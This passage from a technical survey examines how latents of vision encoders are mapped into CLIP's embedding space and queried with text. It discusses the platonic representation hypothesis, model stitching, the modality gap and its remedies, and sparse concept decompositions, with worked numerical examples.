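| CLIP | Captions | 43.9 | 59% |

When a caption made with BEIT named the wrong animal, that animal was closely related to the right one, on average as closely as in the mistakes made with CLIP. BEIT's latents grouped animals by visible features and habitat, such as having flippers or living in water, whereas CLIP's grouped them by species. Linear probes also found less fine detail in BEIT's latents than in CLIP's, so the map probably doesn't cause most of the gap between the two models.

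The encoders also differed in architecture and in how many vectors they passed to GPT-J (196 for BEIT, 144 for CLIP and 2 for the NF-ResNet). The number of vectors can't explain the ranking, because BEIT had the most and did worst of the trained encoders. To check the role of training, Merullo and colleagues tested a BEIT model that had been further trained on class labels. Its caption score was 45.3, slightly above CLIP's, so labels alone were enough to make up the difference.

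This supports a weaker version of the similarity argument. Encoders trained without language share coarse visual properties with a language model, but they often don't separate the categories that words distinguish. Querying such an encoder for "furry animal" should therefore work better than querying it for "squirrel".

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggested in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that results like these arise because neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", whatever their training objective and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

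Their main evidence used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for stronger language models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more candidates. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap was 13.5% with 1,024 candidates and 0.8% with 15 million. An overlap of 0.8% is still far above the level expected by chance, less than one in a million, but the two models' nearest neighbours are almost entirely different. With few candidates, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other car. With millions, it can be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language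 model.

Longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models only up to 100 to 250 words per image, where it was still well below the agreement between two vision models. The relationship between agreement and model strength also flattened when Koepke and colleagues compared recent language models on reasoning tests.

These results weaken the hypothesis more than they weaken the case for maps into CLIP. An alignment map is fitted to CLIP's image embeddings, so it connects two vision models. Pairs of vision models, including DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still agreed strongly when the number of candidates grew. The results matter most for maps like Merullo's, whose target model has never processed an image.

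Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many of the similarity scores used as evidence are above zero even for unrelated latents, and rise with the number of entries in each latent. Searching all pairs of layers for the best match raises them further. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing between the two models' latents many times, recomputed the score each time, and counted only what exceeded the shuffled scores. The convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is a coarse measure, so the remaining agreement may only be about broad categories.

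Linear regression has the same problem. If d entries of a latent are unrelated to the target, a least-squares fit will still explain about d/(n − 1) of the variance on the n images it was fitted to. With 2,048 entries, this is 20% for 10,000 images and 0.16% for ImageNet's 1.28 million. Measuring R² on new images removes the effect.

Researchers also dispute what any convergence would mean. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. The models may instead agree simply because their training objectives are similar. In *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026), vision and text models agreed more closely when each kept its latents more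 stable under small changes to the input, such as translating a sentence into another language and back. Training a model to do the opposite reduced the agreement to chance. If this explanation is right, an encoder with a very different objective may not share the structure at all.

### Joining frozen encoders with nonlinear projectors

A nonlinear method has the highest reported accuracy for this kind of connection. In *Harnessing Frozen Unimodal Encoders for Flexible Multimodal Alignment*, Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2025) joined DINOv2 to a text encoder trained without images. They froze both encoders and trained small networks, called projectors, to bring the embeddings of matching images and captions together. The combined model classified ImageNet images without labelled examples at 76% accuracy, about the same as a CLIP model of comparable size. The projectors had 11.5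 million of the system's 670 million parameters.

The projectors contain nonlinear branches, and the text side has an additional two-layer network. The 76% result therefore shows that the two frozen encoders retain enough information for a small network to match them to each other, but not that a linear map would be enough. Even the simplest version that Maniparambil and colleagues tried on ImageNet, which reached 68.8% accuracy, used a multilayer network on the image side.

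A smaller experiment used a linear layer, with 5,000 captioned photographs and 45 pairs of encoders. The layer reached a lower loss for pairs whose latents had more similar geometry. This is evidence for the similarity argument, but the loss was measured on the same photographs used to fit the layer.

The training data matter too. Maniparambil and colleagues collected 6 million image-caption pairs by searching for about 3,000 concepts, including ImageNet's class names, and used CLIP to choose the captions. When they trained on 14 million pairs from ordinary caption datasets instead, ImageNet accuracy fell to 54%, but matching photographs to captions improved. The projectors evidently learned much of the correspondence between images and words from the pairs, rather than just uncovering one that the encoders already shared.

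### Stitching networks that use different features

If successful stitching shows that two networks capture the same information, stitching should fail when they don't. But Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that late layers of a sender could be stitched to much earlier layers of a receiver with high accuracy, though the two should be at different stages of processing. They suggested that the stitching layer finds some other input that makes the receiver give the right answer.

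In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this with networks whose features they controlled. The receiver recognised handwritten digits in grey images, so it could use only shape. The sender was trained on colour patches containing no digits. The researchers assigned each colour to a digit and trained the stitching layer on the patches. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own task.

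They then replaced the sender with random numbers, drawing one random vector for each class and making thousands of noisy copies of it. When they stitched these copies into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier, it labeled them with 100% accuracy, compared with 76% on real photographs. They also stitched a digit network to itself so that it classified a picture of a 7 as an 8, which worked well in the later layers.

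Smith and colleagues explain these results by clustering. If a sender puts each class in its own tight cluster, the stitching layer only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver classifies it correctly. This contradicts the second premise of the similarity argument. An affine map from d dimensions can send d + 1 points to any positions, provided that no point is an affine combination of the others. The centres of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can meet this condition in a latent with 2,048 entries, and if they do, the map can rearrange them in any way.

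Regression into CLIP is stricter than this, because each image has its own target. A colour patch cannot predict the slant of a particular 7. But a latent that recorded only an image's class could still get an R² equal to the share of CLIP's variance that lies between classes. If that share were 60%, the R² would match many of the fits between real encoders. Retained accuracy is even weaker evidence, since class identity may be enough to produce it. A better test scores the map on classes left out of the fit. A map by Moayeri and colleagues passed this test, so the encoders it connected must share more than class identity.

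*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, a reply to Smith and colleagues, attributes the problem to the usual form of stitching, which ignores what each network is insensitive to. The colour network gives the same latent regardless of shape, and the digit network should give the same latent regardless of colour, but the usual method doesn't check for this difference.

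### What an affine map can add

An affine map cannot compute some concepts, so the simplicity argument is correct on that point. Suppose one entry of a latent is 1 if the left cup is red, and another is 1 if the right cup is red. A weighted sum of these entries cannot detect whether the cups match. With weights u and v, the matching scenes score 0 and u + v, while the others score u and v. Both pairs have the same average, so no threshold can separate them. A multilayer map could detect a match.

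There is also evidence that some of what a query finds comes from the source model. Moayeri and colleagues report that most of their encoders recognised colours better than CLIP, even though the maps were fitted to CLIP's embeddings. The maps probably could not have produced this accuracy unless the encoders' latents already contained colour information.

An affine map includes a constant term that affects every query result. If a latent carried no information, the best map would send every image to CLIP's average embedding. That embedding is closer to some words than to others, so a query would return a plausible list of words even for an uninformative latent. Comparing different images' scores for the same word avoids this mistake, because an uninformative latent gives every image the same score.

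An untrained encoder is a harder control because its latents still depend on the image, so the map can use any image information the random weights preserve. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes stitching from a random network to measure how much the stitching layer has learned by itself. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for random senders, especially at later layers, and Merullo's untrained encoders produced almost no correct animal names. In both cases, most of the success depended on the sender's training. All 27 models in the comparison by Moayeri and colleagues were trained, so their text queries lack this control.

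If a query for "green" succeeds on an untrained encoder, the latent may encode the colour, but the encoder didn't learn to do so. If a query fails on the untrained encoder and succeeds on the trained one, training made a difference, but the encoder may have learned something correlated with the queried concept rather than the concept itself.

### Branches that become birds

Suppose a source encoder's latent is a single number z, which is 1 if the image contains branches and 0 if it doesn't. The encoder does not respond to birds. Of 1,000 fitting images, 200 show branches, and 160 of those also show a bird. Of the 800 images without branches, 40 show a bird. Suppose also that the target is the component of CLIP's embedding along one direction, and that it is 1 for images with a bird and 0 for the rest.

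Least squares gives the map 0.75z + 0.05, so every image with branches gets a bird score of 0.80 and every other image gets 0.05. The R² is 0.56. With a threshold of 0.5, the query "bird" classifies 92% of the images correctly, and it will do about as well on new images from the same collection. It misclassifies a bare tree, which scores 0.80, and a gull on a beach, which scores 0.05.

All three premises of the simplicity argument hold here, but its conclusion is false in the sense that matters. The latent encoded branches, and the link from branches to birds came from the images used for fitting, where the two were correlated. Adding more images of the same kind would only measure that correlation more precisely. On a test set with equal numbers of images showing branches, birds, both and neither, the query is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

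A labelled probe fitted to the same images would make the same mistake. But the person fitting a probe can choose examples that break the correlation, such as birds on lawns and trees without birds. An alignment map serves every possible query, so nobody can balance its fitting images for each one.

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If both branches and birds on branches set off a signal, the correlation alone cannot settle whether the signal means "branches", "bird" or "branches or bird". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores based on covariance cannot settle this question either. Least squares computes W from covariances, so the objection also applies to alignment maps.

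Real datasets contain many such pairs. Moayeri and colleagues used text queries on ResNet-50 latents to detect 28 attributes in RIVAL10, a set of labelled photographs. A typical query ranked an image with the attribute above one without it about 80% of the time. But the attributes nearly determine the class, since a linear classifier given only the true attributes is 94.5% accurate. A latent that recorded "car" and nothing about wheels could therefore do well on a query for wheels. Photographs of cars without wheels, and of wheels without cars, would help show whether a latent records wheels or only cars.

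## The modality gap and its effect on text queries

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings the modality gap (a modality is a type of data, such as images or text). They also found this gap in models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

An alignment map sends latents to the image region, but concept vectors lie in the text region, so every text query of a mapped latent compares vectors across the modality gap.

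### Different averages and separate distributions

Liang and colleagues measured the gap as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding,

g = μ_img − μ_txt

In CLIP, g had a length of 0.82. For comparison, two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart. Because every embedding has length 1, the length of g also follows from three average cosines:

‖g‖² = (average image–image cosine) + (average text–text cosine) − 2 × (average image–text cosine)

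Each average includes all pairs, matched or not. For example, averages of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.16 give a gap of 0.82. The gap is large when embeddings are much more similar to others of their own modality than to those of the other modality.

Image and text vectors can occupy different parts of the space even when the gap is zero. Suppose image vectors spread out along a horizontal axis, text vectors spread out along a vertical one, and both sets average to zero. Then g is zero, but an image vector and a text vector can coincide only where the axes cross.

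A more direct test of separation is whether a classifier can tell image embeddings from text embeddings. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found that two entries of the embedding were enough to tell them apart perfectly. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, compared the distance from each caption to its tenth-nearest image with the distance from each image to its tenth-nearest other image. After they shifted the embeddings so that the caption average and the image average coincided, the captions were still clearly farther from the images than the images were from one another.

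### Why training leaves a gap

Liang and colleagues traced the gap first to the networks' random starting weights. A deep network tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99, and the cone appeared even when the inputs were random noise. Each new set of random weights produced a different cone, so the embeddings of two encoders start out apart.

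One experiment tested how much the starting position matters by training two CLIP models, one from an ordinary start and one whose text embeddings had first been rotated onto the image embeddings. The rotation cut the initial gap from 1.19 to 0.04. After training, the gap was 1.30 in the ordinary model and 0.75 in the rotated one. The starting position therefore accounts for part of the final gap, but training also opened a large gap in the model that began with almost none.

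In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed the difference between modalities as well. They trained two encoders with the same architecture and starting weights to match two randomly altered views of the same handwritten digit. The result depended on the temperature, which is 1/t in the loss formula. At 0.01, the value CLIP reaches in training, the encoders' average embeddings ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could always identify which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09, the distance was 0.07. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also reports a gap at the end of training in a simulation without the other proposed causes, and suggests calling it the "contrastive gap".

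A short calculation shows how a gap can lower the loss. Place every image vector at coordinate β on some axis and every text vector at −β. Let p and q be the directions of the remaining parts, each of length 1. The cosine of an image and a text is then

−β² + (1 − β²) p·q

The first term is the same for every pair, so it has no effect on the loss. The factor 1 − β² shrinks all the differences between cosines, as a higher temperature would. With β = 0.41, half of CLIP's gap, they shrink by 17%.

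Smaller differences lower the loss when the model makes mistakes. Suppose there are two candidate captions, the temperature is 0.01, and the wrong caption scores 0.02 higher than the right one. The loss is 2.13, and halving the difference lowers it to 1.31. When the right caption scores 0.02 higher, halving the difference raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31. If all the differences have this size, halving them lowers the average loss once the model is wrong on more than about 19% of pairs.

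This explains why a gap can be harmless, but not why training creates one, because two cones on the same side of the axis would shrink the differences just as much.

Liang and colleagues found evidence that mismatched pairs affect whether narrowing the modality gap raises the loss. They simulated six image-text pairs on a sphere, with two pairs mismatched so that each image was closer to the other's text. At a low temperature, moving the texts towards the images raised the loss, but when they removed the mismatch, it did not. In real CLIP embeddings, moving the images and texts closer together raised the loss at a temperature of 0.01 but not at high temperatures.

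Captions make some mistakes unavoidable because they leave out most of the image. A photograph of a dog on a red sofa may have the caption "my dog" or "new sofa", and the image encoder cannot predict which. Schrodi and colleagues tested this explanation on pictures of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes, changing only how many attributes the captions mentioned. The gap shrank as the captions mentioned more attributes, and with complete captions training closed even a large initial gap. They then trained CLIP models on 12 million web images with whole, half or quarter captions, and the gap was again smaller with fuller captions.

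They also took a model trained on whole captions and continued training it on quarter captions. The gap grew more when they held the temperature fixed than when the model could adjust it. This fits the calculation above, in which a wider gap has the same effect as a higher temperature. It also fits Mager and colleagues' experiment with digits, because random crops and noise remove different information from the two views.

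Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, propose a different cause, which is that images and texts occupy different flat subspaces. They prove that, with unlimited data and under assumptions about how the embeddings spread out, the loss is lowest when the gap is zero, even if each modality stays in a cone. But if the two modalities occupy different subspaces, the gap shrinks only to the smallest angle between them. CLIP's embeddings do occupy partly different subspaces. However, the proof concerns the lowest possible loss rather than the point at which training stops, and it takes the subspaces as given. Why the encoders place images and texts in different subspaces is still unknown, and unequal information could be part of the reason.

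Encoder size also affects how closely images and captions match. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 CLIP models and found that larger text encoders spread the embeddings more evenly but often left matching images and captions farther apart. For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy fell once the text encoder passed a certain size. They attribute the drop to overfitting. A larger CLIP model is therefore not always a better target for an alignment map.

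### Where mapped latents land

Mapped latents have the same modality gap as the image embeddings, however well or badly the map fits. Least squares sets b = x̄ − Wz̄, so the map sends the average latent z̄ exactly to x̄, the average CLIP embedding of the fitting images. The difference between x̄ and the average text embedding is the gap g. The fit doesn't use the text encoder, so nothing in it moves the outputs towards the text embeddings.

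Least squares also pulls the outputs towards x̄. Write x̂ᵢ = Wzᵢ + b for the mapped latent of image i. Setting the derivative of the squared error with respect to W to zero gives

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ = 0

so the errors are uncorrelated with every entry of the latent. They are then also uncorrelated with x̂ᵢ − x̄, which is W(zᵢ − z̄). When we expand the total variance, the cross-term vanishes:

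Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² = Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − x̄‖² + Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

Dividing both sides by the left-hand side shows that the mapped latents keep only a fraction R² of the original variance. At R² = 0.6, they are typically √0.6 ≈ 77% as far from x̄ as the real embeddings are.

The part of that distance that tracks the real embedding shrinks further. The covariance between x̂ and x equals the variance of x̂, again because the errors are uncorrelated with x̂. If R² is the same in every direction, a regression of the mapped latents on the real embeddings has a slope of R². With an R² of 0.6, an image whose real embedding lies 0.10 from the average in some direction has a mapped latent that is, on average, 0.06 from it.

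To see what this does to a text query, split the score for a concept vector c into two parts:

c·x̂ = c·x̄ + c·(x̂ − x̄)

The first part is the same for every latent and favors some concepts over others. The second part depends on the image, and only this part shrinks. Suppose the first part is 0.22 for "street" and 0.20 for "bicycle". For CLIP's own embedding of a photograph of a bicycle, the second parts are 0.01 and 0.04, so "bicycle" scores higher, 0.24 to 0.23. With R² = 0.6, the expected second parts are 0.006 and 0.024, so "street" scores higher, 0.226 to 0.224. Dividing by the length of the mapped latent doesn't change the order.

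The head start matters most when the images are all alike. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the average embedding, which is 0 if the embeddings point evenly in all directions and 1 if they are identical. For CLIP's image embeddings, it was 0.69 on everyday photographs and 0.99 on photographs of the retina. The square of this length is the average share of an embedding that all images have in common, which was 48% for the everyday photographs and 97% for the retinas. Mapping at R² = 0.6 would raise the share for everyday photographs to about 60%.

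Subtracting c·x̄ from each score removes this advantage. In the example, "bicycle" then scores higher, at 0.024 compared with 0.006. Moayeri and colleagues made the same subtraction and also divided by the standard deviation, so their scores were in standard deviations from a concept's average.

### Four ways to remove one direction

Early studies disagreed about whether the gap does harm. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with larger gaps were, if anything, slightly more accurate. But the models with larger gaps were often bigger and trained on more data, and the relationship reversed when the researchers controlled for such factors. Liang and colleagues changed the gap of a single CLIP model by shifting its embeddings. Narrowing the gap raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%, while widening it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8%.

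Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, attribute the disagreement to researchers using "removing the gap" for several different operations and testing them on different tasks. They examined 23 dataset-encoder combinations, using five CLIP and SigLIP models. For each combination, they pooled the image and text embeddings from half the data and found v, the direction along which the pool varied most. On the other half, v accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared length of g.

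The difference between two averages is a single vector, so it always lies along one direction. Sharma and Saxena found that this direction nearly coincides with the main direction of variation in the pooled data. It is also stable, with a cosine of at least 0.998 between the directions from the two halves. The coordinate along v separated images from texts perfectly, whereas random directions did no better than chance.

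Let β be an embedding's coordinate along v, meaning its dot product with v, and let the mark ⊥ denote the rest of the embedding. The score of image x for concept c is then

x·c = x⊥·c⊥ + β_x β_c

Now write each coordinate as its modality's average plus a deviation: β_x = m_img + r_x and β_c = m_txt + r_c. The product becomes

β_x β_c = m_img m_txt + m_img r_c + m_txt r_x + r_x r_c

For a given image, the terms m_img m_txt and m_txt r_x are the same for every concept, so only m_img r_c and r_x r_c can change how the concepts rank. In the classification tests, m_img r_c alone accounted for 93.8% of the changed predictions, and together with r_x r_c it accounted for more than 99.99%.

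Sharma and Saxena compared four operations on three tasks. Classification compares an image with class names. Standard retrieval searches for the caption that matches an image, or the image that matches a caption. Mixed retrieval searches a collection of both images and captions, where the right answer is always in the other modality from the query. The table gives the change from unmodified embeddings. Retrieval scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when right answers appear nearer the top of the list.

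| Operation | Classification accuracy | Standard retrieval | Mixed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the modality's average coordinate along v | −2.06 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete each embedding's coordinate along v | −2.13 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the coordinate, then rescale to length 1 | −9.14 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the modality's whole average, then rescale | +2.47 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

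The last operation is mean-centring. It was the only one that improved classification, and it did the least harm to standard retrieval.

For classification, Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average coordinate from the image alone. The new score is

(x − m_img v)·c = x·c − m_img β_c

so the operation adds a fixed bias of −m_img β_c to each concept. Suppose the average image coordinate is 0.5. Concept A has a score of 0.24 and a coordinate of −0.30, and concept B has a score of 0.26 and a coordinate of −0.20. After the subtraction, A scores 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.39 and B scores 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36. B was ahead before and A is ahead now, although the image's other coordinates are unchanged.

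Such a reversal helps if A lies farther out on the text side merely because of its wording, but hurts if training used A's coordinate to balance the rest of the vector. In the experiments, 27.1% of predictions changed. Of all images, 7.8% went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. The remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

Mean-centring makes the same correction along v, which by itself lowered accuracy. Its net gain of 2.47 points must therefore come from removing the part of the average that lies off v and from rescaling the vectors. Since g lies almost entirely along v, the part off v is nearly the same for images and texts. Mean-centring therefore seems to improve classification mainly by removing what images and texts have in common, rather than by closing the gap between them.

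Rescaling after deletion causes a different problem, because it can change the ranking of captions. A vector of length 1 with coordinate β has length √(1 − β²) after the coordinate is deleted, and rescaling divides by that length. Take two captions whose scores after deletion are 0.30 and 0.28, and whose deleted coordinates were −0.30 and −0.50. Dividing by 0.954 and 0.866 gives 0.314 and 0.323, so the second caption overtakes the first because more of its length was along the gap direction. Sharma and Saxena corrected for this by multiplying each score by a power of the lost length, and they calculated the power from the geometry of the embeddings. The correction recovered 95.4% of the lost retrieval performance. Using a single power for all models and datasets did almost as well, averaging 0.841 compared with 0.844.

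The gap clearly harms mixed retrieval because an image is closer to almost any other image than to its own caption. Captions hardly ever reached the top ten, and the unmodified score was 0.0002. In a larger set of 48 tests, deleting the coordinate along v raised the score to 0.216, and mean-centring raised it to 0.242. Deleting a random direction had no effect.

Sharma and Saxena also predicted the effects for a model with a different architecture before testing it. They got the direction right in 10 of 12 cases but usually got the size wrong. The signs of the effects in the table are therefore a better guide to a new target model than their sizes.

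### Mean-centring, shifts and projections for text queries

A text query of a mapped latent can take two forms. One scores a single latent against many words, which resembles classification. The other ranks many latents for a single phrase, which resembles searching for images with a caption. The effect of mean-centring on each is easiest to see from the product before rescaling:

(x̂ − μ_img)·(c − μ_txt) = x̂·c − μ_img·c − x̂·μ_txt + μ_img·μ_txt

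When we rank words for a single latent, the last two terms are the same for every word, so only μ_img·c affects the order. This is the head start from the bicycle example. When we rank latents for a single phrase, μ_img·c is constant, so only x̂·μ_txt affects the order, and it lowers the rank of latents that resemble texts in general.

Mean-centring is therefore the natural choice for scoring one latent against many words. The case for it is stronger with mapped latents than with CLIP's own embeddings, because shrinkage makes the head start relatively larger. Sharma and Saxena tested only CLIP's and SigLIP's own embeddings, so the argument for mapped latents rests on the algebra. For ranking latents by one phrase, leaving the vectors unchanged is safer, because all four operations lowered performance on the comparable task.

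The images used to compute the average affect what the scores measure. If all the latents come from one kitchen, subtracting their own average removes whatever the scenes have in common, so "kitchen" scores about zero overall and a query can pick out the scene with a kettle in it. Subtracting an average over varied photographs keeps the "kitchen" score high for every scene. The kitchen average is suited to comparing scenes, and the average over varied photographs to describing a single scene.

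Shifting the image embeddings by −g moves their average onto the text average, but it also favors words that resemble many other texts. The shift changes the score by −g·c = −μ_img·c + μ_txt·c. The first term removes the advantage of concepts close to the average image, and the second gives one to concepts close to the average text, whatever the image shows.

Yi and colleagues compared such a shift on a CLIP model with removing the few embedding entries that differ most between images and texts, and with projecting both modalities onto a shared subspace. They measured the gap as the angle between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

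| Method | Gap on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74.7° | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Shift | 7.0° | 81.0% | 60.4% |
| Removal of entries | 72.5° | 14.9% | 49.5% |
| Projection onto a shared subspace | 5.4° | 86.4% | 62.5% |

The projection closed most of the gap with little downside, but it didn't improve accuracy on any dataset tested. It is useful to someone who needs images and texts in the same region for another reason, such as mixed search.

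Grouping is another such reason. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, argue that the gap has little effect on rankings but makes clustering worse, because clustering depends on absolute distances. If a cluster contains equal numbers of images and texts separated by a constant gap of 0.82, the gap shifts each vector 0.41 from the cluster's centre, perpendicular to the differences in meaning. Clusters that contain only mapped latents don't have this problem, because all their members are on the image side.

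Dhimoïla and colleagues removed more than the averages. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each embedding as a sum of a few learned features, and deleted the features that were active only for images or only for texts. This merged the image and text distributions. Their measure of lost retrieval performance was 0.125 for the smaller CLIP model and at most 0.021 for the other five models. However, the autoencoder reproduced only about 74% to 89% of the embeddings' variance. They also trained it on real embeddings, and mapped latents lie closer to the average, so it might not decompose them correctly.

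Partial shifts can work better than complete ones. Restrepo and colleagues moved image and text embeddings towards each other in ten steps and, at each step, trained a linear classifier on both together. Closing part of the gap generally helped, but closing all of it sometimes reduced the gain slightly. These results don't show how far to shift the embeddings for a text query, because the classifier could adapt to each shift by learning from labelled examples and a text query can't.

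### Noise, re-alignment and image substitutes

Adding noise during training can reduce the effect of the modality gap on networks that take CLIP embeddings as input, since these networks may be trained on image embeddings and later receive text embeddings. *GenRL*, for example, has a trained component called an aligner to bridge the gap when a user gives its agent a text prompt. Image embeddings vary little along the gap direction, so a network can give that direction a large weight with little effect on its training error. A text embedding lies far away along that direction, so the large weight produces a large error. With random noise in the training inputs, large weights increase the training error, so the network learns smaller ones.

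However, the noise does not reproduce the gap. In CLIP's 512-dimensional space, random noise of length 1 typically moves a vector only about 0.04 along any one direction, while the gap is 0.82. The noise makes the network less sensitive to all directions, including useful ones.

Adding noise to the latents does not help an alignment map close the modality gap. Noise of variance σ² on each entry changes S_zz to S_zz + nσ²I on average, where n is the number of images. This is ridge regression with α = nσ², which pulls the mapped latents even closer to the average image embedding and does not move them towards the texts. The same penalty could help a map from CLIP to an encoder's latents, because that map has to accept text embeddings.

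A linear re-alignment fits a second map, from the embeddings of captions to the embeddings of their images, and applies it to the concept vectors. Yi and colleagues proved that rotating one modality's subspace onto the other's would match every pair perfectly if distances among the images equaled distances among their captions, but this condition doesn't hold in CLIP. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the image embeddings and the text embeddings of each class in several datasets. For each class, they ranked the other classes by closeness in each modality and compared the two rankings. On CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet, about half of all pairs of classes were in a different order, as expected for unrelated rankings. On CIFAR-10, the figure for CLIP was 34%. A rotation can't correct these differences because it leaves distances within each modality unchanged.

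A least-squares map from texts to images can do better than a rotation because it can stretch some directions and shrink others. However, it needs captioned images and works best on phrases that resemble the captions. It also shrinks the concept vectors towards the average image, for the reason derived above. This raises all the cosines and makes the differences between concepts small relative to their shared component, so the scores still need mean-centring.

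Another option is to change the target model. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs with a modified loss, in which some of the wrong candidates for an image are other images. Swapping 1% of the items reduced the gap from 0.88 under the usual loss to 0.12 and raised ImageNet accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0%. Swapping half of them reduced the gap to 0.05 but lowered accuracy to 46.3%. Raising the temperature to 0.7 closed the gap almost completely but cut accuracy to 15.5%. All of these models were less accurate on ImageNet than the original CLIP (about 68% at this size), so the original is still the better target for text queries.

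Finally, a researcher can replace the concept vector with the average embedding of the images that score highest for the phrase in a large collection. Both sides of the comparison then lie in the image region. The gap has little effect on the search, since it ranks images for a single phrase. Passing the selected images through the encoder under study and the alignment map before averaging them would also give the query the same shrinkage as the latents.

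The substitute vector contains everything the selected images have in common. For "skis", most of the images will also show snow and people, so a snowy slope without skis may get a high score. The method also fails without warning if the collection has no good examples, because the search always returns images, even if none match. It works best for concrete objects that appear against many backgrounds, and worst for concepts such as "about to fall", for which CLIP may select the wrong images.

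## Concept vocabularies fixed in advance

Most text queries use a concept vocabulary that a researcher chose before seeing any scores. The researcher scores each mapped latent against every word on the list and reports the words that score highest. Some word always scores highest, even if nothing on the list describes the scene, so when a concept is missing, the researcher reports the nearest listed word instead.

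### Missing words and their substitutes

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* contains examples of such substitutes. Its method, EZPC, explains CLIP's classifications with phrases that GPT-3 wrote, including 4,751 for ImageNet. For a photograph of a train, the top phrase was "a bus lane", ahead of "rail vehicle", and the top ten included "a taxi stand" and "lots of fire hoses". For an agama, a kind of lizard, the top phrases were "a whiptail lizard" and "a lizard", but "a grouse" came fifth. Someone who saw only the phrases could not tell which to believe.

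A latent can encode a concept that the list omits, so a concept may be missing from the top results because it is missing from the list. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several models on images of synthetic robots and left the shape of the robots' feet off the list of concepts. In one model, a probe trained on robots with new types of feet recovered the foot shape with 99% accuracy, although the model made little use of it. A probe trained only on familiar types was between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones.

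A longer list misses fewer concepts, but it also contains more irrelevant words that can score highly by chance. A correct word ranks first only if it outscores all of them. If the scores of irrelevant words are independent and follow the same bell curve, the highest of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 15,000 is about 4 above.

### Sparse decomposition over a large vocabulary

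Scoring each word separately also causes a problem with near-synonyms. If "dog", "puppy" and "canine" are all on the list, they may take the top three places for a photograph of a dog on a beach, ahead of "beach". In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) chose the words jointly, by looking for a short list whose weighted sum comes close to the image embedding.

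Its vocabulary contains 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, chosen for how often they appear in a large collection of web captions. Bhalla and colleagues pruned it so that no two entries had a cosine above 0.9. They mean-centred the image embeddings and the concept vectors, rescaled both to length 1, and minimised

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

where z is the image embedding, the columns of C are the concept vectors and w holds their weights. The penalty λ sets most of the weights to exactly zero. At the values Bhalla and colleagues used, usually 0.2 to 0.3, between 5 and 20 words remained.

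For example, let z be (0.8, 0.6), "dog" (1, 0), "puppy" (0.98, −0.20) and "beach" (0, 1). The cosines with z are 0.80 for "dog", 0.66 for "puppy" and 0.60 for "beach", so the two highest-scoring words are near-synonyms. With λ = 0.2, the decomposition gives "dog" a weight of 0.6, "beach" 0.4 and "puppy" zero, because "dog" already accounts for what "puppy" would add.

The weights cannot be negative because most concepts have no opposite, so a negative weight on "tiger" wouldn't describe anything. Even antonyms such as "day" and "night" do not point in opposite directions in CLIP's space. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the sums came slightly closer to the embeddings, but the words matched human captions less well.

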